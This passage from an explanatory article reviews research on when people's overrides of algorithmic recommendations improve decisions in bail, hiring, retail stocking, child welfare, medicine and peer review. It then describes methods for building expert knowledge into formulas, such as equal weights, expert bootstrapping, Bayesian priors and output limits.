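The estimates for individual judges were imprecise, so Angelova and colleagues split the judges into those who were at least 90% likely to be worse than the algorithm and the rest. The misconduct rate was 3.5 percentage points above the algorithm's in the first group and 1.5 points below it in the second.

The two groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, at the same levels of risk and for defendants with similar records. Years of experience, gender, race, political party and a law degree did not predict which group a judge belonged to. Police work was the only background that did, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

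The difference seems to lie in how the judges used private information. The researchers trained a model to imitate each group's release decisions using only the facts the algorithm used, so the model reproduced the judges' habits without anything else they knew. The better judges outperformed their group's model, so their departures from habit contained useful information, which is what a positive *C* means in the lens model. The other judges did worse than their group's model because their departures added noise.

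Some of this noise came from the report. The worse judges were much less likely to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more willing than the better judges to release people whom a court officer had flagged for an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim, even though those flags did predict misconduct.

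The worse judges also reacted to events that had nothing to do with the defendant. After they handled the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for other defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. The drop was largest two shifts after the case, at about 12 points, according to a chart in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). The better judges did not change their release rate significantly.

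In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford, and less to race. They were also more likely to attach conditions to release, such as drug treatment or supervision, and less likely to require cash bail. These conditions may have prevented some misconduct. If so, part of the better judges' advantage came from the conditions and not from more accurate predictions.

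Sorting judges by their results also makes the better group look more skilled than it is, because some of its members were just lucky. But luck was not the whole explanation, since judges who performed better in the earlier half of their cases also tended to perform better in the later half. The correlation was 0.64 after the researchers adjusted for statistical noise.

### People who override often

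In hiring, unlike among the judges, overriding more often was a sign of overriding badly. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated each applicant green for high potential, yellow for moderate or red for low. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whom they liked.

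Using the test helped the firms hire people who stayed about 25% longer. This matters because workers in these jobs get several weeks of paid training, and half of them leave within about three months.

For each person hired, the researchers counted one "exception" for every applicant with a better colour whom the manager passed over. They divided the total by the largest number of exceptions possible with the same applicants and the same number of jobs. For instance, a manager with two jobs to fill and three green and two yellow applicants might hire one of each colour. She passed over two greens to hire the yellow, which makes two exceptions. If she had hired both yellows, she would have passed over three greens for each, making six. Her exception rate is 2 ÷ 6, or 33%. Hiring yellow applicants because no green ones are left does not raise a manager's rate.

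On average, managers made 22% of the possible exceptions. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average hired people who stayed 6–7% less time than those hired by other managers at the same location. The test also helped less at locations with more exceptions. It increased how long people stayed by about 9%, down from about 25%, where the exception rate was one standard deviation above average.

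The firms later hired some of the applicants whom managers had passed over, which allowed a more direct check of the managers' choices. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds chosen ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed about 12% longer. Passed-over greens also stayed 4% longer than the yellows chosen ahead of them, but chance could explain that difference.

The researchers found no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired faster workers, which might have been a reason to accept shorter stays. They could measure output per hour for about a quarter of the hires.

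The data behind these results did not record job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after a green one turned down the job appears to have made an exception. The results were similar when Hoffman and colleagues looked only at groups with enough green applicants to fill every job, where this error is less likely. The main comparison is between managers who make many exceptions and managers who make few. It shows that the frequent overriders used their freedom badly, but not that every exception was a mistake or that a firm would gain by banning exceptions. Managers' knowledge might also be more useful when hiring for skilled jobs or jobs that depend on teamwork.

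A firm cannot use the override rate to measure skill without checking the outcomes. A high rate was associated with worse hires in these 15 firms, but in the court it did not indicate which judges were good.

### Cases in which overrides help

An organisation can measure the effect of overrides most directly by ignoring some of them at random. A car-parts retailer did this in an experiment described in Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020). The retailer's algorithm flagged poorly selling products for removal from each store. Its buyers, who decide what the stores stock, rejected more than half of these recommendations, according to an account from George Mason University, where Kushwaha teaches.

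In a 12-month experiment covering more than 30,000 products, the retailer followed its buyers' overrides in some randomly chosen stores and ignored them in others. Stores that followed the overrides made 5.77% less profit. The retailer observed outcomes both with and without the overrides, so it did not have to estimate missing ones. It also did not need to set separate values for *B* and *C*, because it measured profit, which already included the costs of wasted shelf space and lost sales in dollars.

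The average doesn't show how much the effect differed between products. The overrides raised profit by more than 23% for products new to the market but lowered it for established and declining products, which made up most of the stock.

Kesavan and Kushwaha think the buyers did better on new products because the algorithm had no sales history to learn from, while the buyers could ask suppliers. Owners of cars under warranty usually get parts through dealers, so the manufacturers that supply dealers learn early which parts are failing. Interviews confirmed that buyers and suppliers often discuss these failures. The experiment did not test this explanation separately, but it is plausible, and it is a better guide to which overrides will be good than a general claim that buyers have a feel for the market.

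People can also help when the algorithm's data are wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied such a fault at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, where staff began seeing a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls in August 2016. During the study period, which ran to the end of 2017, database queries sometimes wrongly returned zero for facts such as a family's past contact with child services. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off.

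The researchers later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. The results of the investigations supported these choices, as more than half of the families whose scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others.

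Staff were less good at catching scores that were too high. The tool labelled the riskiest calls for mandatory investigation, which staff could skip only with a supervisor's approval. Staff investigated 66% of all calls with this label, and 57% of those labelled only because of the fault. The lower rate shows that they noticed something was wrong, but they still investigated most of the wrongly labelled calls. Some of those families may have needed an investigation for other reasons.

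The staff did use the tool. Before the mandatory label was introduced, they investigated 58% of the calls that would have qualified for it, and afterwards they investigated 71%. This check is needed because a worker who never looked at the scores would also seem to resist the faulty ones, since she would be judging from the correct records.

Staff could catch the errors because they had heard the call and could still open the original records, which contained the correct information. They had also learned to do the job without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who join after the tool is introduced will develop the same skill. They counted a score as wrong if it differed from what the tool should have calculated, so their study is good evidence that people can catch faulty data, but much less evidence that people can predict better than a tool that is working properly.

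### What to log

An organisation can only do these calculations if it records the right facts at the time of each decision.

| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| Every recommendation, including the ones people follow | The organisation needs them to calculate *A* and *o*. |
| The recommendation and score exactly as the person saw them, with the inputs and the version of the model | De-Arteaga and colleagues could not reproduce the fault afterwards, so they could not work out what faulty scores earlier calls would have received. |
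| The direction of the override | The break-even point may be 10% in one direction and 90% in the other. |
| The person's reason, written before anyone knows the outcome | People find better reasons once they know how a case ended. |
| What happened between the decision and the result, such as a refused job offer or a supervisor's veto | Hoffman and colleagues could not tell some forced choices from real exceptions. |
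| Who decided, when, and how the case reached that person | Someone who gets the easy cases will look skilled. |
| The outcome, or a note that nobody can observe it | Counting unknown outcomes as successes makes cautious people look better than they are. |

The reason recorded for an override should show what kind of disagreement it was. A hotline worker may agree that a family is at high risk and still decline to investigate because a colleague visited last week. Including her choice in *q* would treat it as a failed prediction and make her look worse at predicting than she is. A short list of reasons, such as "the data are wrong", "I know something that is not in the data" and "the risk is acceptable", is easier to analyse than free text, though a line of text is useful for details.

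Even a perfect log will lack some outcomes, such as whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan. If mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, a lender can follow the algorithm in a random sample of overridden cases, as the retailer did, and track the results. Otherwise, it can assign cases to staff at random and compare staff who approve different shares of them, as the bail researchers did.

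### How many cases it takes to judge one person

Suppose a loan officer has made 20 overrides with known outcomes, and 12 of them corrected an error. Her success rate is 60%, and the break-even point is 50%. With so few overrides, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%, so her overrides may be making decisions substantially worse or much better.

The table shows how many overrides an organisation needs to have an 80% chance of showing that someone is better than 50%, at the usual 5% significance level. The last column assumes that the person overrides 10% of their cases and that every outcome eventually becomes known.

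| True share of overrides that hit an error | Overrides needed | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | about 780 | about 7,800 |
| 60% | about 195 | about 1,950 |
| 70% | about 47 | about 470 |

The bail study describes most of its estimates for individual judges as too imprecise to identify which judges were good, even with an average of about 610 cases and 110 overrides per judge.

Comparing many people at once also makes it easy to mistake luck for skill. If 60 loan officers all have a true success rate of 50% and make 20 overrides each, about three of them will get at least 14 right by luck. A manager who gives those three more freedom should expect their success rate to fall back to about 50% the following year.

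She can reduce this risk by moving each person's result towards the average of the whole staff, and moving it further when there are fewer overrides. If *m* is the staff average, *x* the person's own success rate and *n* her number of overrides, the adjusted estimate is

*m* + *w*(*x* − *m*), where *w* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *m*(1 − *m*)/*n*)

*τ* is the standard deviation of true skill among the staff. Suppose the staff average is 40% and *τ* is 10 percentage points. For the officer with 12 good overrides out of 20, *w* is 0.45 and the estimate is 49%, just below the break-even point. If she had made 120 good overrides out of 200, *w* would be 0.89 and the estimate would be 58%.

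Most organisations will not have 200 overrides with known outcomes for each person, but they can learn much sooner by pooling overrides across staff. Thirty officers with 20 overrides each have 600 in total, enough to estimate their combined success rate to within about four percentage points. The organisation can then divide those 600 by direction, reason and type of case. The retailer's experiment suggests that this is worth doing even when the average result is bad, because splitting the results by type of product showed where the buyers were worth listening to.

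## Testing whether people know something the algorithm does not

Paul Meehl gave the classic example of a justified override. A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg, which the formula does not take into account. She can safely predict that he will stay at home.

The broken leg is a good reason for an exception because anyone can check it and it nearly always keeps people at home. Suppose the formula gives a 90% chance that the man will go out, so the odds are 9 to 1. If a fresh fracture is 100 times as common among people who stay at home as among people who go out, the odds become 9 to 100, a chance of about 8%. If the observer had noticed only that the man looked tired, and tiredness is twice as common among people who stay at home, the odds would be 9 to 2, and he would still have an 82% chance of going out.

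Most of what people notice about a case is more like the tiredness. Meehl thought mental health professionals rarely, if ever, have a fact as clear as a broken leg. But almost every case has some unusual detail, so anyone who wants a reason to make an exception can usually find one. Most of the bail judges did worse than their algorithm because of the exceptions they made.

### When a hunch deserves trust

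It is easy to explain a broken leg to a colleague, but an experienced nurse may sense that a baby is ill without being able to say why. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, set out when such a hunch deserves trust. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein had studied experts whom he admired, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree, but they agreed on two conditions:

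- The environment is regular enough to provide valid cues, meaning signs that really do go with the outcome.
- The person has had enough practice to learn those cues. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that experience teaches people only if the feedback is immediate and accurate.

Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions when they look for infections. An infection has early signs, and a nurse sees many babies and soon finds out which of them were ill. In research that Kahneman and Klein describe, nurses could detect life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not explain how. By asking about specific incidents, the researchers identified a range of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

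A stock trader gets feedback every day but doesn't meet the first condition, because there are no reliable cues to learn through practice. If public information could reliably predict a share's price, other traders would already have acted on it and the price would have moved.

The conditions apply to tasks, so one person can be an expert at some parts of her job but not others. Auditors, for example, may be good at judging hard data such as unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

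An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition is right, because a wrong intuition feels the same as a right one. Kahneman and Klein give the example of Julie, a student about to graduate who could read fluently at age four. Most people who are asked to guess her grade average immediately think of one as impressive as her early reading, although early reading is only weakly related to later grades.

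These conditions help an organisation decide where to look for expertise, but they cannot show that an expert knows more than the algorithm. A nurse's hunch, for example, may come from a change in heart rate that the monitor has also recorded.

### The swapping test

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, developed a way to check this with past cases. The idea is to find cases that look the same to the algorithm and see whether the expert could still tell them apart. Let *X* be the facts available to the algorithm, *Y* the outcome and *Ŷ* the expert's judgement. If she adds nothing to the recorded facts, then

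*Y* ⊥ *Ŷ* | *X*

which means that for anyone who already knows *X*, learning her judgement does not help to predict the outcome. The test has five steps:

1. Collect past cases with the recorded facts, the expert's judgement and the outcome.
2. Pair cases whose recorded facts are identical or nearly identical.
3. Count the expert's errors.
4. Toss a coin for each pair. If it lands heads, swap the two judgements, so that each case gets the judgement the expert made about the other. Then count the errors again.
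5. Repeat step 4 many times, and see how often the shuffled judgements do as well as the real ones.

Suppose Ann and Beth arrive at a hospital with the same blood pressure, pulse and test results. The doctor admits Ann and sends Beth home. Ann then needs emergency treatment and Beth recovers, so both decisions were correct, and swapping them would have produced two errors. If the doctor had used only the recorded facts, she would have had no reason to admit Ann rather than Beth, and would have been just as likely to get both wrong. One such pair could easily be luck, but if swapping makes the decisions worse in pair after pair, the doctor was probably using something that is not in *X*.

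Most pairs are uninformative because the doctor's judgements or the patients' outcomes are the same. If she admitted both patients, swapping her judgements changes nothing. If she admitted only one but both recovered, swapping only moves her error from one patient to the other. When both the judgements and the outcomes differ, a swap either adds one missed danger and one false alarm or removes one of each, so the result does not depend on which error is worse.

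This lets us do a simplified version of the test with pencil and paper. Take 10 pairs in which both the judgements and the outcomes differ. An expert with no extra knowledge has a 50% chance of being right in each pair, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely sequences of right and wrong. One sequence has all 10 right and ten sequences have exactly 9 right, so the chance of getting at least 9 right is 11/1,024, or about 1%. An expert who does that well probably knows something the algorithm does not. The chance of getting at least 8 right is 56/1,024, or about 5.5%, so a score of 8 is much weaker evidence.

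A small test can easily miss an expert's knowledge. In simulations by Alur and colleagues, a test with 25 informative pairs had an 80% chance of detecting an expert who was right in about three quarters of them. With 150 pairs, the test had the same chance of detecting an expert who was right in only about 60%.

The test can also give a false alarm, finding expert knowledge that isn't there, if the paired cases are not alike enough. If one patient has a pulse of 90 and the other a pulse of 120, a doctor can tell them apart using a fact that the algorithm also has. In a simulation with 500 cases and an expert who had no extra knowledge, the test gave a false alarm every time when all the cases were paired. Using only the closest pairs is safer, though it leaves fewer pairs to test.

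### Emergency doctors and bleeding patients

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals with bleeding in the gut. They wanted to know whether the doctors who admitted these patients or sent them home knew anything beyond the nine facts used in the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which include blood pressure, pulse and fainting. They counted an outcome as bad if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to be readmitted within 30 days.

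The table compares the doctors' decisions with rules that admit everyone above a certain score.

| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Decisions that were right | Patients with a bad outcome who were admitted | Other patients who were sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients the doctors chose | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Scores above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Scores above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
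| Scores above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

Comparing the accuracy of the score and the doctors gives little reason to think that either ranks patients better. Alur and colleagues describe the score as arguably more accurate, but the rules that beat the doctors on overall accuracy also admit fewer patients. The rule that admits about as many patients as the doctors did is about as accurate as they were.

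The swapping test showed a difference that doesn't appear in these totals. The researchers formed 1,808 pairs, most of them identical on all nine facts. The decisions and the outcomes both differed in 70 pairs, and the doctors were right in 66 of those. None of 1,000 random shuffles did as well as the real decisions. The result was similar for the 1,000 closest pairs, which were all identical on the nine facts. Among these, the doctors were right 42 times and wrong twice.

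The doctors may have known, for example, whether a patient took blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The score doesn't include this, and the patient's record may not either, but a doctor can ask the patient.

The definition of a bad outcome may make the doctors look better informed than they were. Suppose two patients are equally ill, and the doctor admits one and sends the other home. The first receives urgent treatment and counts as a bad outcome. The second recovers slowly at home, or goes to a hospital outside the system, and counts as a good one. The pair then counts in the doctor's favour even though she could not tell the patients apart. Alur and colleagues point out that a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decides on the treatment, and that their data include returns to the same hospital system, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

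### Finding the cases where people help

Pairing works for nine simple facts, but no two X-rays are identical. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore replace pairs with larger groups of cases that a chosen set of models cannot tell apart. A group *S* qualifies if every model *f* in the set satisfies

|Cov(*f*(*X*), *Y* | *X* ∈ *S*)| ≤ *α*

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, and *α* is a small tolerance. Within such a group, each model's predictions have almost no connection with the outcome. If a person's judgements do vary with the outcome there, she is adding something the models lack.

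The researchers also prove that if *α* is close to zero, a simple formula based on the person's judgement has a mean squared error within the group at least 4 × Cov(*Y*, *Ŷ*)² lower than any of the models. Suppose half the patients in a group are ill. The models can do no better than give every patient a 50% chance of being ill, for an error of 0.25. A doctor calls 70% of the ill patients ill, but also 30% of the healthy ones. The covariance between her judgement and the outcome is 0.35 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10, so using her judgement reduces the error by 4 × 0.10² = 0.04, to 0.21.

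They tried this on 500 chest X-rays, using eight leading algorithms from a public competition and three radiologists. For a partly or fully collapsed lung, the radiologists and the algorithms were about equally accurate overall. But in 148 patients, nearly 30% of the total, all eight algorithms predicted a collapse. The percentages in the paper imply that 106 of these patients had one and 42 did not, which gives these results:

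| | Collapses found, out of 106 | Healthy patients cleared, out of 42 | Total right, out of 148 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each algorithm | 106 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 |

The radiologists did better than every algorithm in this group on the paper's measure of accuracy, which gives a score of zero to anyone who answers "collapsed" for everybody. But radiologist 1 cleared 18 healthy patients and missed 17 collapses. If missing a collapse is even 15% worse than a false alarm, a hospital would do better in this group by following the algorithms than by following any of the three radiologists.

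The radiologists' opinions still provide useful information. In this group, 72% of patients had a collapsed lung, compared with 79% of those whom radiologist 1 also diagnosed with one and 49% of those she cleared. A 49% risk is too high to send someone home, but the difference could help a hospital decide whose scan to recheck first.

All three radiologists saw only the X-ray, so their advantage came from reading the same image differently, and a better model might learn to do the same. Part of the advantage may also not be real, because the "correct" answer was the majority vote of five other radiologists. People with similar training may make the same mistakes, and a shared mistake would count as skill here. The researchers found a similar pattern for two of the four other conditions they examined, but had too few cases to be sure about the remaining two.

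People can still add useful information when the algorithm is tested against a larger set of models. In another experiment, people looked at photographs of groups who had tried to solve an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. An algorithm used 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages. It was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best-performing set of human participants. The researchers designed it so that no decision tree with up to five levels of yes-or-no questions could substantially improve on its predictions. Even so, people's guesses helped predict which groups had succeeded among those the algorithm scored similarly.

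### Knowing more and deciding worse

An expert can pass these tests and still be the wrong person to make the final decision. Alur and colleagues simulated an outcome that was the sum of two variables and random variation. The algorithm used only one of the variables but gave it the right weight. The expert saw both, but she noticed only whether each was positive or negative, and her judgements were noisy. Her mean squared error was 2.67, twice the algorithm's 1.33, and rescaling her predictions as well as possible reduced it only to 1.92. Yet the swapping test detected her extra knowledge in 94% of the simulations.

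Whether an override improves a decision depends on what the person knows and how well she uses it. Only a small minority of bail judges used their private information well enough to beat the algorithm. So even when a test shows that staff know something the algorithm does not, an organisation still has to measure whether their overrides improve decisions. It could also change what the staff see. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) proposes that an algorithm highlight the most relevant facts of a case instead of recommending a decision, so that people can combine those facts with their own.

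The tests also assume that the expert's judgement does not affect the outcome. Kahneman and Klein mention an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he did not wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease. He would have passed the swapping test easily, because his checks made his predictions come true.

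Finally, the expert may know something that the organisation could record. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score turns exact measurements such as blood pressure into a few broad levels, so the emergency doctors' advantage might have come simply from using the exact readings. Alur and colleagues checked this by pairing patients on the exact readings instead. In the 1,000 closest pairs, the doctors were right 36 times and wrong 6 times, so the readings probably do not explain all of their advantage. A hospital could also record whether each patient takes blood thinners, match patients on that too, and run the test again. If the doctors then did no better than chance in a large enough sample, their advantage probably came from knowing who takes blood thinners, which the hospital could ask on its admission form.

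## Building human knowledge into the algorithm

A hospital can easily add a question about blood thinners to its admission form because the answer is yes or no. Other expert knowledge is harder to record, such as which facts matter, how a biopsy looks or when a price is absurd. If an organisation builds this knowledge into its algorithm, every case benefits, and nobody has to spot the cases that need an override. Some methods take one conversation with an expert, while others need her report on each case.

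### Choosing the facts and adding them up

An expert can contribute a lot just by naming the facts that matter and saying which way each one points. Dawes showed that a formula can predict well with nothing more than this from the expert. It takes four steps:

1. Ask experts which facts to use.
2. Ask them whether a higher value of each fact should raise or lower the prediction.
3. Put the facts on a common scale by subtracting each one's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Otherwise, a test score that varies by hundreds of points would drown out a grade average that varies by one.
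4. Add up the results, with a minus sign for facts that should lower the prediction.

Dawes used an equally weighted sum of test scores, grades and college selectivity to predict how faculty would later rate 111 graduate students at the University of Oregon. The sum had a correlation of 0.48 with the faculty ratings, compared with 0.38 for regression weights applied to new students. The correlation for the admissions committee's own ratings was 0.19, although Dawes could check those for only 23 of the students.

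Exact weights matter less than you might expect. Suppose *X* and *Y* are two unrelated facts, each scaled to have a variance of 1. The formula 2*X* + *Y* gives *X* twice the weight of *Y*, and *X* + 2*Y* does the reverse. Each sum has a variance of 4 + 1 = 5, and their covariance is 2 + 2 = 4. Their correlation is therefore 4/5 = 0.8, so the two formulas will put most people in a similar order.

Good weights also need a lot of data. According to Dawes, an organisation may need 15 or 20 past cases for each fact before regression weights predict new cases better than equal weights do. A clinic with ten facts would need 150 to 200 patients with known outcomes. Equal weights need no outcomes, so an organisation can use them even when it cannot measure the target, though it then cannot check the formula's accuracy. In 1970 Dawes suggested a points system for sharing out cuts in fellowships at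 his university and was told "you can't systemize human judgment". Six months later, the committee adopted such a system because it had realised that it could not defend cuts based on intuition.

The method assumes that a higher value of each fact always points the same way, whatever the other facts are. Body temperature breaks this assumption because high and low readings are both bad signs, but an expert can fix this by recording the distance from normal instead. Equal weights also cause errors when several facts measure the same thing, because that thing is then counted several times. The worst mistake is to get a direction wrong, because a useful fact then makes the prediction worse.

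### Replacing the expert with a copy

Some experts cannot say which facts they rely on, but an analyst may be able to infer this from their past judgements. The analyst collects an expert's judgements of, say, 200 cases and fits a formula that predicts those judgements from the recorded facts. The organisation then uses the formula in place of the expert. Psychologists call this *bootstrapping*. The analyst doesn't need to know how the cases turned out, because the formula predicts only the expert's judgements.

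Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, worked out when such a copy will predict better than the original. He tested the idea on 29 clinical psychologists who used 11 personality-test scores to judge whether psychiatric patients were neurotic or psychotic. For 26 of the 29, the copy was more accurate than the psychologist. The copies were generally more accurate even when Goldberg built them from a small set of cases and tested them on new ones.

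A copy can beat the original because it applies her habits without her noise. In the lens model, the copy is perfectly consistent, so *R*ₛ is 1 and its accuracy is *G* *R*ₑ. It loses any insight the expert shows when she departs from her habits, which *C* measures. The copy is therefore better when

*G* *R*ₑ (1 − *R*ₛ) > *C* √(1 − *R*ₑ²) √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

The left side is what she loses through inconsistency, and the right side is what she gains from insight. For the earlier expert with *G* = 0.8, *R*ₛ = 0.8 and *R*ₑ = 0.44, if *C* is zero, her accuracy is 0.28 and her copy's is 0.35. She would beat her copy only if *C* were above 0.13, but *C* is usually close to zero.

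Dawes compared copies with other simple formulas, including some with random weights. A computer generated 10,000 sets of these weights, making sure that each fact still raised or lowered the prediction as it should. The table shows average correlations with the outcome.

| Prediction | Judges | Copies of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
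| Neurosis or psychosis (861 patients, 11 scores) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades (90 students, 10 facts) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings (111 students, 3 facts) | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The copies beat the judges every time, but random weights did about as well as the copies or better. So the copies probably did well because they used the facts consistently and in the right directions. The judges' sense of how much each fact matters probably contributed very little. An organisation that already knows which facts to use and the direction of each would do better to weight them equally than to copy its expert. Regression was clearly the best method only for the psychiatric patients, where there were about 78 cases for each score.

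In 1979 Dawes knew of one published exception. Forty-three bank loan officers judged which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt, using five financial ratios. They were right 74% of the time and their copies 72%. Goldberg then noticed that many of the ratios had lopsided distributions. When he rescaled them before building the copies, 72% of the copies beat the officers they came from. A bad copy may therefore reflect careless model-building and not an expert's special insight. (One ratio alone, assets to liabilities, classified 80% of the firms correctly.)

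A model that copies an expert's average habits repeats her systematic mistakes and discards her private information. The better bail judges outperformed the models of their own habits, while the other judges did worse than theirs. An organisation should therefore compare each expert with her model on new cases before replacing her.

### Scoring defined features

An algorithm that copies an expert's judgments cannot examine a new biopsy or listen to a job applicant. An organisation that needs an expert to do this can ask her to score particular features and let a formula combine the scores. In a structured interview, for example, interviewers ask every applicant the same questions and rate each answer on a fixed scale. Doctors did something similar when they coded biopsies from patients with Hodgkin's disease, and their codes predicted survival.

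To use expert judgement in a formula, the organisation chooses the features, describes what each score means and has experts score each feature before they form an overall view. It should also have two experts score some of the same cases. If they often disagree about a feature, its definition is probably too vague. The method fails when experts let an overall impression influence every score, as when an interviewer likes an applicant and rates every answer highly, because the formula then counts the same impression several times.

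Scoring can also separate questions of fact from questions of value. In 1974 the police in Denver wanted to switch to a hollow-point bullet, which they said was better at stopping a person from shooting back. Opponents said it caused far worse injuries. Both sides found ballistics experts and argued about particular bullets. As Dawes recounts, the researchers Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve. They said it should stop an attacker, avoid serious injury and spare bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on all three.

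The policymakers could not agree on the weights, so Hammond and Adelman used equal ones. The formula picked a bullet that was better at stopping an attacker than the standard one and less likely to injure people than either the standard bullet or the hollow-point. The city council and the other parties accepted it. Equal weights are still a value judgement, but here they only decided among eight bullets. Every other bullet was worse than one of those eight in some respect and better in none, so it could not have scored highest under any sensible weights.

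Having experts score every feature of every case is expensive. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) studied how to collect human scores only where they help in *When Should Humans Step In?*. They used 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and divided the reviewers' task into ten aspects, such as originality and the rigour of the evidence. A language model scored every paper on all ten aspects. A selection rule then chose which aspects human reviewers should also score, and a formula combined all the scores to predict the reviewers' average overall score.

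In the simplest version of the rule, the value of a human score for aspect *j* is

value = *β*ⱼ² × *v*ⱼ

Here *v*ⱼ is the variance in the human scores that the AI's scores cannot predict, and *β*ⱼ is how strongly that unpredicted part affects the final score. Suppose originality has *β* = 2 and *v* = 0.04, for a value of 0.16, and clarity has *β* = 0.5 and *v* = 0.09, for a value of about 0.02. The AI's scores predict human scores less well for clarity, but it makes more sense to ask people about originality because originality affects the final score more.

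GPT-5-mini's direct estimates of a paper's final score were off by 1.91 points on average. A formula fitted to the model's scores for the ten aspects was off by about 0.7, so much of the improvement came from correcting the AI against past reviews, with no human input on the new paper. Adding one well-chosen human score reduced the error to less than 0.55. With two or three human scores, the formula did as well as with all ten. When a weaker AI model did the scoring, the formula needed four or five human scores to do so.

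It worked less well to ask people about the aspects where they and the AI seemed to disagree most, or to choose aspects by importance alone. Using one fixed list worked better than choosing different aspects for each paper, probably because there were too few papers to learn when to vary the list. A conference could therefore start with a short form that asks every reviewer the same two or three questions.

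However, a language model extracted the "human" scores from finished reviews, without anyone asking the reviewers, and the formula then predicted the overall scores that the same reviewers had given. The study therefore shows that a few aspects capture most of a reviewer's opinion, but not that the opinion is right. It may also overstate how much work reviewers would save, because someone who answers only a question about originality still has to read the paper.

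### Starting estimates, directions and limits

An expert may also know something about a whole class of cases, such as how well a new kind of product is likely to sell. She can put this into the algorithm as a *Bayesian prior*, an estimate made before any data arrive, together with a measure of how uncertain she is. The algorithm then combines the prior with the data:

estimate = (*m*/*s*² + *x*/*d*²) / (1/*s*² + 1/*d*²)

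Here *m* is the expert's estimate, *s* is its standard deviation, *x* is the average in the data, and *d* is the standard deviation of that average.

Suppose a buyer expects a new product to sell 100 units a week, give or take 20. Sales in the first four weeks average 60, and weekly sales have a standard deviation of 40, so the standard error *d* is 40/√4 = 20. The buyer's forecast and the sales data get equal weight, so the estimate is 80. If sales still average 60 after 16 weeks, *d* is 10, the forecast's weight falls to 0.2 and the estimate is 68. The buyer's knowledge therefore counts most when the product is new, which is when the car-parts retailer's buyers were most useful.

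The method fails if she is overconfident. If she had said "give or take 5", the estimate would still be 92 after 16 weeks. The organisation can check for overconfidence by comparing her past estimates with what happened. If the true figure often falls far outside her range, the organisation should widen the range before using it.

An expert can also specify whether a fact should raise or lower the algorithm's prediction. A lender might insist that more missed payments never lower the predicted risk of default, even if a few odd cases in its data suggest otherwise. Such a rule helps most when data are scarce, but it can do harm if the expert is wrong. Records can mislead both the expert and the algorithm. If a hospital gives extra care to pneumonia patients who have asthma, its records may show that these patients die less often than others. An algorithm that predicts deaths under the hospital's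 current practice should keep that pattern, but one used to decide who needs the extra care should not treat asthma as a sign of safety.

The simplest restriction is an upper or lower limit on the algorithm's output. Chen, Hu and Li (2022), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, give the example of a petrol station whose pricing software recommends $5.10 a gallon. The manager thinks that $5.00 is the most she can charge, because the station around the corner charges $4.80. If *X*ₐ is the algorithm's price and *X*ₕ is her limit, the final price is

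min(*X*ₐ, *X*ₕ) = min(5.10, 5.00) = $5.00

If the software recommends $4.90, she follows it. She doesn't need to know how the software works, so a limit is practical for software that a firm buys from someone else.

Whether the limit helps depends on the best price. If that is $4.95, the limit brings the price closer to it, but if it is $5.20, the limit moves the price further away. Chen and colleagues prove that a limit usually adds nothing when the algorithm gets closer to the best decision with more data and the person's limit does not. With enough data, the algorithm is then right more often than the limit is. They find three situations in which a limit can still help:

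- The algorithm leaves out something important, such as a competitor's price.
- The algorithm assumes the wrong kind of relationship, such as a straight line between price and demand when the real one is curved. A manager who just remembers which past price made the most money is less exposed to this error.
- The data contain errors, such as misreported sales, that would distort the algorithm's answer more than the manager's rule of thumb.

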